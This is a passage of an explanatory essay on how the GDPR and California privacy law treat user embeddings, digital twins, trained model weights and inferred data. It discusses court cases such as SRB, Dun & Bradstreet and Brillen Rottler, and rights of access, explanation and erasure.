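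A person is identifiable if someone could single her out by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. The Court disregards means that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort. Lawyers long disagreed about whose means count. Some argued that data are personal for everybody if anybody can identify the person. Others argued that the same file can be personal data for one company and not for another.

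The Court adopted the second view in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, to comment on a decision about compensation. The SRB received 23,822 comments, gave each a random code, and sent 1,104 of them to the consulting firm Deloitte (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*). Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

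The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) sets out three findings from the judgment. A comment that expresses a personal opinion relates to its author, and no one needs to examine its purpose or effect to establish this. Pseudonymized data, which a company can link to a person only with information that it keeps separately, are not personal data in every case and for every holder. But the SRB had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them from the codes, because the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does.

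According to Chiara, a recipient in Deloitte's position can treat the data as non-personal only if the safeguards actually prevent it from attributing the data to anyone, it cannot undo them or identify people by another route, and it does not pass the data to someone who can. If it does, the data become personal again, even if it didn't know what the next recipient could do.

The European Commission soon tried to write this approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of two proposals published on November 19, 2025, would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and several other digital laws. Under one clause, information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

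As Chiara reads the judgment, the part of the clause about later recipients goes further than the Court did, although the Commission presented the clause as following the Court's case law. A data broker could hold vectors it cannot link to individuals, sell them to a platform that can match them to accounts, and argue that it never handled personal data. The EDPS and the national regulators objected, and the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the changes would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

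The member states sided with the regulators. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the three institutions can't begin negotiating a final text until it does. The Commission's wording could still return in those talks, but for now the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *SRB*.

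### Trained models

The weights of a trained model contain no entry under Elena's name, and regulators have disagreed about whether such weights can be personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model cannot be anonymous if its developers designed it to supply information about the people whose data trained it. One example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it. A LoRA adapter trained on Elena's writing is the text equivalent.

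All other models need a case-by-case assessment. The EDPB reasons that personal information can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody meant to store it, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the parameters and the likelihood that someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, are insignificant.

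The assessment depends on who can access the model, since a model that anyone can download faces more attackers than one available only to a company's employees. Regulators should also look at how the company has tested the model against attacks, such as attempts to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. The company has to document all this, and if the documentation doesn't let a regulator confirm that the model is anonymous, the regulator may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

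Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken a very different view five months earlier. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into fragments, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how the fragments tend to follow one another. It may learn that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in *Mühe*, German for "effort"), but that is a fact about German and contains no information about Mia Müller. HmbBfDI adds that recovering training text takes expert attacks, and that checking the result requires the original training data. It doubts that such attacks are reasonable means of identification. On this view, people can demand access to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or have them erased, but have no rights over the model itself.

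The argument from fragments would also imply that text files contain no personal data. A text file stores a name as a series of characters, none of which refers to anybody, but the file still contains personal data because a reader can recover the name from the arrangement of the characters. HmbBfDI anticipates a version of this reply and points out that no key exists that would restore the whole training set from the weights. But the GDPR covers any information about a person, so recovering some of the training set would be enough.

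Whether that is practical is a factual question, and HmbBfDI's position on it looks weak. Pesch (2025) notes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pretrained language models, and that asking a chatbot a simple question beginning "Who is" can be enough. The BfDI (2025), Germany's federal regulator, also says that such models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Pesch cites two independent sources who say that HmbBfDI itself dropped its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

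Even if HmbBfDI were right about language models, its reasoning wouldn't help a company that keeps user embeddings. The embeddings in its paper represent fragments of words, while YouTube's represents Elena. HmbBfDI accepts that a library card number is personal data for anyone who can look up the borrower in the library's database, and YouTube can similarly look up whose vector it has.

### Five models under the definition

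Elena's embedding is personal data as long as YouTube keeps it tied to her account. It is information even though no one can read it. It relates to her by content because the software computed it from her viewing, and by purpose and effect because YouTube uses it to choose what she sees. The codes stored beside it are her data for the same reasons.

Suppose YouTube sends the vector to an outside analytics firm under a random code. The vector remains personal data for YouTube, and Elena is entitled to know who receives it. Whether it is personal data for the firm depends on what else the firm has. A vector of 1,152 numbers is nearly unique to one user, and Liu and colleagues found that it hardly changes from day to day if the user's history stays the same. A firm with a slightly older copy attached to a name could therefore probably match the two. If the firm has nothing to match the vector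 with and cannot get anything, the vector may not be personal data for the firm.

Two complications favor Elena. If the firm works on YouTube's behalf and under its instructions, Chiara suggests that the test may be whether YouTube can identify her, in which case the firm could not avoid its duties by pointing to the codes. And if the firm can use the code to pick out her browser and show it an advertisement, the firm arguably singles her out even without knowing her name.

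A twin built from Elena's public posts is her personal data too. The definition makes no exception for published material, and under *SRB* a person's opinions relate to that person. Removing her name would rarely make the data anonymous, because anyone who searches for one of her sentences may find the original post. The twin's answers to questions she has never discussed are inferences about her, so they are personal data even when they are wrong. If the operator trains an adapter on the posts instead of putting them in a prompt, the EDPB's example of the mimicked voice also covers the adapter.

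A demographic persona is different because it isn't meant to describe a particular person. Suppose a market researcher asks a language model to answer as a 38-year-old mother who does judo and plans to move, and the description happens to fit Elena. Nothing in it came from her, no one is using it to evaluate her, and it has no effect on her. It becomes her personal data if the researcher attaches it to her customer record. Custers and Vrabec make the same point with a statistic. That 55 percent of teenagers play video games is nobody's personal data, but a 55 percent probability that John, a teenager, plays them is John's personal data.

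The law therefore treats two models differently even if they predict a person almost equally well. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, a language model given 14 demographic facts was about as accurate as one given a person's full survey record. A researcher who runs the first model as a generic persona may owe Elena nothing, while whoever holds her full record has to answer her requests. This difference is defensible if the aim is to protect people from others who keep and act on files about them, but it gives less protection to someone whose main concern is being predictable.

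Shared parameters are the least certain of the five. Elena's clicks moved them slightly, but a weight that millions of people have adjusted contains little about any one of them, and in most cases nobody could get her information back out. In those cases the weights are not her data, although the company must be able to demonstrate this. But shared parameters can also be personal data. The memorizing models that Zheng and colleagues describe at Meta hold most of the signal about individual users in their tables of trained weights. If Meta's software can look up an entry by a user's account number, that entry is that user's personal data, even though an engineer would call it part of the model.

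### Political opinions and other sensitive inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR gives some personal data stronger protection. It prohibits processing special category data, including personal data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Whether a model of Elena falls under this ban depends on how broadly "revealing" is interpreted.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that data falls under the stricter rules for sensitive data if a reader can deduce sensitive information from it. Lithuanian law required some people in public positions to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These included the name of a spouse or partner, which often indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation.

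A year later, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court dealt with data collected in bulk. According to the EDPB's summary of the judgment, if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The Court also held that the ban applies whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information or the information is correct.

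Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose study found a left-right direction in a reconstruction of X's user embedding, have since turned to the legal consequences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, arrange four kinds of AI system according to how deliberately they profile people:

- X's advertising system offered labels that advertisers could use to include or exclude people. The research group AI Forensics found that TotalEnergies had excluded users interested in Green politicians, and Dell those who engaged with content labeled "#lesbian".
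- Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, publishes a note when people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. To do so, it has to estimate each rater's viewpoint, and in 13 countries Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that these estimates lined up with established political scales.
- X's recommender learns users' politics as a by-product of predicting whom they will follow. As far as anyone outside knows, no engineer asked it to.
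- Chatbots infer traits from passing remarks, such as a user's ethnicity from a name or gender from a sport, and the inference can change the career advice they give.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that all four violate the GDPR. Article 9 treats sensitive data that a company's software inferred the same as sensitive data the company collected. The Court has extended the ban to data that reveal something sensitive through an "intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", and they argue that a recommender performs such an operation when it encodes users' politics and uses that information to choose content. A platform also cannot plead ignorance, because researchers can now locate the political direction inside a model.

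One objection is that this would make most recommenders unlawful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti themselves say that politics affects so much of what people read and whom they follow that any good predictor of online behavior will probably encode their politics. They call the result a double bind. If the law ignores passive profiling, a platform can find the political direction, use it for targeting, and say that it never profiled anyone. But covering passive profiling would put a very large class of AI systems in breach.

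A narrower reading of Article 9 might avoid both outcomes. Anyone who reads a spouse's name can make the deduction at once, but nobody can infer a person's politics from a vector until someone has found the right direction. Article 9 could apply only when the company, or someone else with access to the vectors, has found that direction, or only when one of them has found it or could easily do so. The first version would reward companies for not looking. The second would still cover the recommenders of nearly every large platform, since a few thousand accounts with known politics are enough to find the direction.

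The objection also overstates the ban's effects. Platforms could still ask for explicit consent and run a less personal feed for people who refuse. They could also remove the political direction from the recommender's model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment relied on estimated political positions for thousands of users, which a platform could hardly compile without breaking Article 9 itself. They instead propose training the recommender so that it can't predict the leanings of known politicians and parties, but they don't report testing this.

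The case against the advertising labels and Community Notes is strong, because both systems process estimates of people's politics or sexuality by design. For recommenders, the Court's wording supports Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, but none of its judgments discussed here concerned an unlabeled direction in a vector. A court might hesitate to rule that platforms cannot legally show the ordinary social media feed to anyone who has not explicitly agreed to it.

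### Rights over inferred data in Europe and California

Elena doesn't get every GDPR right over an inference just because it is personal data. Custers and Vrabec examined which kinds of data each right covers. They found that every right covers data a company obtained from the person or from somebody else, but coverage of data the company inferred itself is much less uniform. The last column of the table summarizes their reasons.

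| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous | Partially | Article 13 concerns data collected from the person; a reading based on purpose could bring inferences under Article 14 |
| Access (Article 15) | Partially | Partially | The GDPR's preamble mentions doctors' diagnoses, but trade secrets and other people's rights limit access |
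| Rectification (Article 16) | No | No | A person can rarely prove a prediction wrong |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | No | General profiles are not personal data until a company applies them to someone |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Yes, through the right to object | Yes, through the right to object | The text links the two rights |
| Portability (Article 20) | Likely no | No | The text covers only data that the person "provided" |
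| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes | Both articles mention profiling |

Most of these answers depend on the GDPR's wording. The clearest case is portability, the right to take one's data to another service. It covers only data that a person provided, and Elena provided her clicks but not the conclusions that YouTube drew from them. Custers and Vrabec think this reading defeats the GDPR's purpose, because the rights exist to give people control over their data, and someone who learns only what she already told the company gains very little. They would extend the rights to inferences and profiles, with exceptions where a company can justify them. They respond to objections about the effort involved by arguing that a company that can extract an inference to make a decision about someone can also extract it to show to that person.

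Custers and Vrabec's "no" for rectification rests on a practical reason, not on the right's wording or purpose. Article 16 gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data and doesn't exclude inferences. But Custers and Vrabec argue that if a company says Elena has a 75 percent chance of developing an illness within five years, she can't show that the figure is wrong, even after the five years have passed. That is true of probabilities, but many inferences are plain statements that she can check, such as "has children" or "vegetarian". They also say that John, whom the database lists as female, can have the entry corrected. A better answer would be that the right covers inferences that a person can show to be false.

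Custers and Vrabec's answer that people can't have categories and profiles erased also needs qualification. Elena can't have a company delete the category "likely movers", which describes thousands of people. But the record that puts her in that category is information about her, and by their own account of personal data it should count as an inference she can have erased.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 avoids some of these arguments by explicitly defining personal information to include inferences drawn from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behavior or attitudes. A label such as "likely to move house" fits that definition without any debate about content, purpose and effect. A 2024 amendment, Assembly Bill 1008, added that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is closer to the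 EDPB's position than to Hamburg's.

However, some rights don't cover all the information included in the broad definition. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, points out that the statute limits certain rights to information that a business collected from the consumer. The right to deletion is worded this way. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know what a business holds also covers inferences the business generated itself. If Elena lived in Los Angeles, she could demand to see the label "likely to move house", but a company could argue that it has to delete only the browsing history it used to infer the label.

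## The right to see the model

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets Elena ask YouTube, OpenAI or her survey company what it holds about her. The company must confirm whether it is processing her personal data and send her a copy, normally free of charge. Her right to an explanation is much narrower. If the company makes automated decisions about her, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 22, these are decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, such as refusing an online loan application.

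Under Recital 63, a passage of the GDPR's preamble that helps courts interpret Article 15, people should have access to their personal data so that they can know about the processing and verify that it is lawful. Access should not harm the rights of others, including trade secrets and software copyright, but a company can't refuse all information on those grounds.

*Getting Data Subject Rights Right* (Ausloos, Mahieu and Veale, 2019), a submission to the European Data Protection Board, points out that people can't sensibly ask for correction or deletion until they know what data a company has about them. Its example is Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who asked Facebook for his data and received an enormous PDF that included supposedly erased items. His complaint to the Irish regulator eventually led the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down Safe Harbour, an arrangement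 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

### Explanations of automated decisions

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

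A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same formula had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

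The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. This settled a long argument among lawyers, some of whom thought the GDPR required only general information in advance. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK has to be able to understand which of her data the agency used, however complicated the system. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

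The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A company that believes the requested information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

An explanation short enough for CK to understand will usually omit the details she would need to check it. The expert's list would have made a check possible, but few customers could have carried it out. The ruling leaves much of the checking to regulators and courts, which can obtain the details and compare them with the explanation. That is reasonable if they take up the case, but it does little for someone whose complaint is still waiting to be heard.

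The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had reached similar results in April 2023, in three cases that London drivers brought against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, reports that the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weights at an aggregate level. The drivers had to be able to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola invoked trade secrets, but the court found it neither necessary nor proportionate to withhold everything when they could disclose part.

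The court limited these explanations to decisions without meaningful human involvement. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, in the dispute over deactivated accounts, Uber failed to show such involvement for three of the four drivers. It had not heard their side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's result. Metikoš objects to the limit because software can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Article 15 requires explanations "at least" for fully automated decisions, which is compatible with either view, and the CJEU's answer in CK's case dealt only with fully automated decisions.

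The drivers won in court but did not immediately get their information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance.

### What seeing a vector could mean

None of these cases involved an embedding. Choosing videos for Elena's homepage probably does not affect her as seriously as refusing her a loan would, so she could demand a copy of her vector but perhaps not an explanation of her recommendations. Sending her only the numbers may still not be enough, because the Court of Justice of the EU held in CK's case that everything a company provides under Article 15 must be intelligible. YouTube could show her at least five things.

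The simplest form of disclosure is the raw numbers, all 1,152 of them. Elena would learn that the vector exists and, if she asked twice, how much it had changed. She would not learn what it predicts, because a single number in an embedding means nothing by itself. In the toy example, her vector after the click was (0.97, −0.11) and Article A's was (1.0, 0.4). Suppose the company rotates every vector by 90 degrees. Elena's becomes (0.11, 0.97) and the article's becomes (−0.4, 1.0). Both of her numbers have changed, but the dot product is still 0.93 and her predicted chance of clicking is still 0.72. She would therefore be wrong to read a large first number as a strong interest in something.

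Raw records can also be hard to understand. In *Getting Data Subject Rights Right*, Ausloos and colleagues report that Spotify sent one of them 845 megabytes of text in 2018, covering six months of use. The entry for adding one song to a playlist took up 171 lines, partly in unreadable code. They argue that complexity is no reason to withhold such data. They want companies to send all of it in a format that software can process, and to add simpler versions for people who can't analyze it themselves.

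That approach suits embeddings, because researchers can use numbers that Elena can't. If a few thousand volunteers with known politics gave a university their vectors, its researchers could look for a left-right direction in them. They wouldn't have to rebuild the embedding from recommendations, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to do for X. One vector reveals almost nothing about other people or about YouTube's software. The main risk is to Elena, since anyone who obtained her vector and knew the direction could infer her politics.

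YouTube could instead give her labels from probes. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a known trait from a vector, and the left-right direction in X's embedding is an example. Elena might learn that her vector places her somewhat to the right, or among parents. These labels are easy to understand, but also easy to trust too much. Suppose 250 of 1,000 users are parents, and a probe for "has children" is right for 80 percent of parents and 80 percent of everyone else. It correctly labels 200 of the parents, but it also labels 150 of the 750 others as parents, so only 57 percent of the people with that label have children. A company that reported the probe as "80 percent accurate" would mislead Elena about how likely her label is to be right.

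A probe also finds only the traits somebody looks for, and the recommender might not use a trait that a probe can detect. To train a probe, the company needs data on other people whose traits are already known. For politics or religion, it would also have to make a sensitive inference about Elena just to show it to her, so it should ask for her explicit consent first. The labels would reveal little about how the software works, but they would show what the company could target, which is one of the better reasons to want them.

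Nearest neighbors would show Elena whom the system treats as similar to her. She might recognize herself in a list of people who watch judo, cook and have young children. But people can be close in an embedding for different reasons. A divorce lawyer and someone whose marriage is ending may watch the same videos. This form also exposes other people most directly. If Elena had recently watched mostly videos about depression and found a colleague among her neighbors, she would learn that the colleague had probably watched similar videos. YouTube could avoid most of this exposure by instead showing her the nearest videos, or statistics about her 500 nearest neighbors. A competitor that collected many such lists could still learn how YouTube groups its catalog.

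A right to query the model would let Elena ask for its predictions directly. She could ask how likely she is to click on a given article, or question her digital twin to see what answers the company's customers get from it. This is the closest she can get to seeing the model in use. However, a 73 percent chance of clicking means something different if the average user's chance is 20 percent than if it is 72, so a reply that includes the average would be much harder to misread.

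The GDPR does not clearly give Elena this right. Article 15 covers data the company is processing, and a prediction doesn't exist until someone requests it. Companies would also resist, with some reason, because a competitor could train a copy of the model on a large number of its answers. Limiting the number of questions would reduce that risk. Impersonation is another risk. A jealous partner with Elena's password could question her twin about matters she has never discussed, and if the service let users describe themselves, they could describe someone else instead.

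Counterfactual explanations, the form the Court suggested for CK, describe what would have changed the result. Of the five forms, this is the only one Elena could learn from what to do differently. In the toy example, her chance of clicking on Article B would be 23 percent instead of 33 if she had not clicked on it before. A real system uses thousands of events, so removing one would rarely make a visible difference. But YouTube calculates the vector afresh from her history, and could recalculate it without her judo videos to show her what they contribute to her homepage.

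A company can mislead a customer even if every counterfactual it gives her is true. Suppose a phone company requires 60 points for a contract and Elena has 52. She would have qualified with two more years at her current address, which would add 8 points, or by living in a different district, which would add 10. If the company mentions only the two years, she won't learn that it marks people down for where they live, which may be the part of the system most open to challenge. Requiring companies to report the factors with the largest effect would help. Counterfactuals usually don't include other people's data, but each one discloses a little about the system's cutoff, and a group of customers who pooled theirs could reconstruct part of the formula.

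For a recommender, the most useful answer would probably combine the raw vector, a set of predictions shown next to the average user's, and a few counterfactuals about whole groups of records. YouTube could produce all of these with software much like what it already runs. Under current law, Elena can count on getting only the raw vector, the part she is least able to use.

### What chat assistants show their users

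Chat assistants are easier to inspect. In late 2026, Claude's users can read and edit each saved topic, while ChatGPT's users get a summary. That summary is incomplete, so Elena might find her allergy in it but not a detail that ChatGPT took from a connected Gmail account.

A formal request can return more than these pages show. The files OpenAI sent to participants in Dash and colleagues' study contained their individual memory entries. The format has changed since then, but the legal position should be the same. Loomba and Leong note that an assistant's saved memory may look like a conventional database of personal information, with the usual duties of access, correction and deletion. If so, OpenAI must give Elena the whole file on request, not just a summary.

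Neither company's list of saved notes includes what the language model infers about her while it answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a 2024 paper by Yida Chen and colleagues, describes an early demonstration of how to show these inferences. The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of a version of Llama 2, a Meta language model now several generations old, to read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and economic status. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the estimates and updated them as the conversation went on.

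Users could also override an estimate, and the model's answers changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a probe normally provides, because it indicates that the model was using something close to what the dashboard displayed. In a small study, 19 participants valued seeing the estimates, used them to spot biased answers and felt more in control. The dashboard covered only four traits that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

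The career advice that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe shows that the problem did not end with Llama 2. For recommenders, the 2026 method of breaking user embeddings into readable patterns does not require choosing four traits in advance. The right of access is poorly suited to a chatbot's estimates, however, because they exist only while the model is processing the conversation. By the time Elena's request arrives, there is normally nothing to copy, so a company would have to show her the estimates during the conversation.

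### Correcting a prediction and moving it elsewhere

Custers and Vrabec doubt that people can have inferences corrected, because nobody can prove a prediction wrong. Ausloos and colleagues argue that the right to rectification does cover a company's opinions and inferences, including profiles. Specifying what kind of error the person alleges resolves much of this disagreement.

Suppose a streaming service estimates that Elena has a 31 percent risk of canceling, and she stays. That outcome is consistent with the estimate, since most people with a 31 percent risk stay. But the estimate could still be wrong in three ways. The service may have calculated it from someone else's behavior, for instance because her son uses her account. It may be out of date. Or it may be badly calibrated, for example if only 10 percent of customers with that score canceled. Elena can prove the first two errors from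 her own records, and the law should let her get them corrected. She can't detect the third, because only the company or a regulator can compare thousands of scores with what customers did.

Loomba and Leong treat a false memory, such as a note that a user is no longer allergic to gluten, as an accuracy problem. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and California's law includes a right to correction. A note like that is simple to fix, but nobody could say what the correct numbers in an embedding would be. The only workable remedy for an embedding is to correct the history and recalculate it.

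The right to portability probably excludes inferred data, which is a legal obstacle to moving a profile to a rival service, but a technical obstacle may matter more. As the rotated example shows, the numbers are meaningful only together with the vectors of the articles, so Elena's YouTube vector would be useless to another video platform. Similarly, an adapter trained for one language model generally won't work with a different one. Her viewing log and her assistant's notes would transfer well, because a rival could compute its own vector from the log and any language model can read the notes.

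The format of the data still matters. The Ola drivers asked for theirs in machine-readable form, and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the Amsterdam court did not accept PDF files as machine-readable. A person who gets her log in a usable format loses little by leaving the vector behind, although the new service will have to learn from other users' behavior before it can predict hers as well as the old one did.

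### When a company may refuse a request

A company can already refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that the request meets that standard. The dispute in 2026 is over how much the requester's motives should count.

In *Brillen Rottler* (2026), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a man in Austria signed up for a family-run German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. According to the Court's press release, *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), the optician refused, citing reports and blog articles that he systematically signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000.

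The Court held that even a first access request can be excessive if the company shows that the person made it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. Evidence can include a public record of the person making many requests followed by claims, the time between signing up and making the request, and the fact that the person provided the data without being obliged to. The Court also confirmed that people can claim compensation when a company violates their right of access. Losing control of their data, or being uncertain whether a company is processing it, can be enough if they prove actual damage and were not its main cause.

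The Commission's Digital Omnibus would let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The accompanying recital's examples of abuse include provoking a refusal to claim compensation, making a request only to harm the company, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The recital would also treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive.

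EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec make that argument most concretely in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. As Turki reports, they asked how the amendments would have affected four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola. An employer could argue that a worker who requests her data as evidence for an employment dispute is not trying to protect that data. The worker might then have to word her request more precisely, challenge a refusal or find a lawyer, all to get information that the employer already has.

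This is a legal thought experiment from an institute with a clear interest in the outcome, and the actual Uber case only partly supports it. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, on an earlier ruling in that dispute, reports that the court found no abuse. The drivers did not need to give special reasons, and it was enough that they wanted to check whether the data were correct and lawfully processed. That is a data protection purpose, so the drivers might well have satisfied the new clause too. But the clause would let Uber begin by disputing their motives, and most people who ask for their file have more than one motive.

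The BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, supports letting companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. But it wants the GDPR's own text to define an excessive request, because the criteria appear only in the recital. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report that received support or input from Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, calls the criticism partly overstated. It points out that the recital's examples describe people who exploit the procedure, not journalists or workers seeking evidence, and that companies would still have to prove they had grounds to refuse.

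The same report also contains a strong argument against the clause. Its economic analysis concludes that the benefit would be small, because existing law and *Brillen Rottler* already deal with abuse. The burden would fall on investigative journalists, advocacy groups and people who contest AI-driven decisions, whose requests do the most public good. CERRE also cites a figure from noyb that companies don't properly answer 83.5 percent of requests. Because noyb campaigns and litigates on this subject, its figure may not describe the average request, but even a much lower rate would make unjustified refusals and poor answers a bigger problem than serial claimants.

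The EDPB and the EDPS have proposed limiting the clause to requests made with an abusive intention and deleting the presumption against broad requests. Their version would stop someone like the newsletter subscriber without making Elena justify her curiosity. Lawmakers still have time to adopt it, as *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027.

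The presumption against broad requests would especially hinder people who want to see a predictive model. Under the recital, their requests should be as specific as possible. But Elena cannot know that YouTube keeps a vector of 1,152 numbers and 40 short codes about her, so she can only ask for everything the company holds.

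## The right to have the model deleted

Elena may not care to see everything a company holds about her and may simply want it gone. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, lets her ask for that, but a company doesn't have to delete data just because she would prefer it. She needs one of the six grounds in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016):

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used them.
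- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She objects to the processing, and the company has no overriding reason to continue, or she objects to direct marketing.
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the company to delete the data.
- The company collected the data from a child through an online service, on the basis of consent.

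The United Kingdom's version of the article, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, opens with the same grounds.

Withdrawing consent leads to deletion only if the company was relying on consent. Suppose a social network asks Elena whether it may infer her interests from her private messages, and she agrees. If she later withdraws her consent, the network has to delete the inferred interests. It can keep the messages while she uses the service, because it needs them to display her conversations. Many companies instead base profiling on their "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, so their users have no consent to withdraw.

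She then has to object. If she objects to direct marketing, the company must stop using her data for it, whatever its reasons, and delete the label "likely to move house". If she objects to other profiling, such as personalized recommendations, she has to give reasons related to her own situation. The company must then either stop or show compelling grounds that override her interests, and she can have the data frozen while it decides. An objection to marketing alone probably won't get her embedding deleted if the network also uses it to rank her feed.

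A company can refuse erasure as far as it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. The research exception applies only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting Elena's data would probably not do either for a survey company with thousands of panelists.

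Companies often apply these rules badly. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) is based on investigations by 32 supervisory authorities during 2025, in which 764 organizations answered a questionnaire. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions. Some organizations applied them without examining the individual case, and some rejected an extremely high share of requests. The EDPB rated compliance as "average". That rating may be too high, since the results exclude organizations that ignored the questionnaire.

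### The duty layer by layer

The duty to delete is clear for raw records. If a ground for erasure applies and no exception does, YouTube has to delete Elena's viewing log. It must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Many organizations anonymize data instead of deleting them, which can be enough if nobody can identify the person afterwards. But the EDPB found that some only replaced names with codes or masked part of the record. Doing this to a log of several thousand videos would do little to prevent identification, because hardly anyone else has watched the same ones.

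The company has an equally clear duty to delete person-specific state, such as a label, an embedding, a memory file or an adapter, because the right to erasure covers inferred data. Elena should ask it to delete the records and the state together, so that it can't rebuild the state from the records.

Most of the disagreement is about weights shared across users. A company can delete weights stored under one person's account number, and arguably must, while that person has no claim to weights that are anonymous. Deletion is harder when information about a person is spread across weights shaped by millions of people but can still be extracted. Article 17 of the GDPR then applies in principle, but the company may have no practical way to comply.

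Stored outputs, such as yesterday's 73 percent chance of a click, must also be deleted. But if a drinks company questioned 2,000 digital twins about a new flavor and kept only the overall percentage, Elena can't have her twin's contribution removed from it. Article 17 also doesn't cover future predictions, so to prevent those she has to stop the processing.

### Requests against trained models

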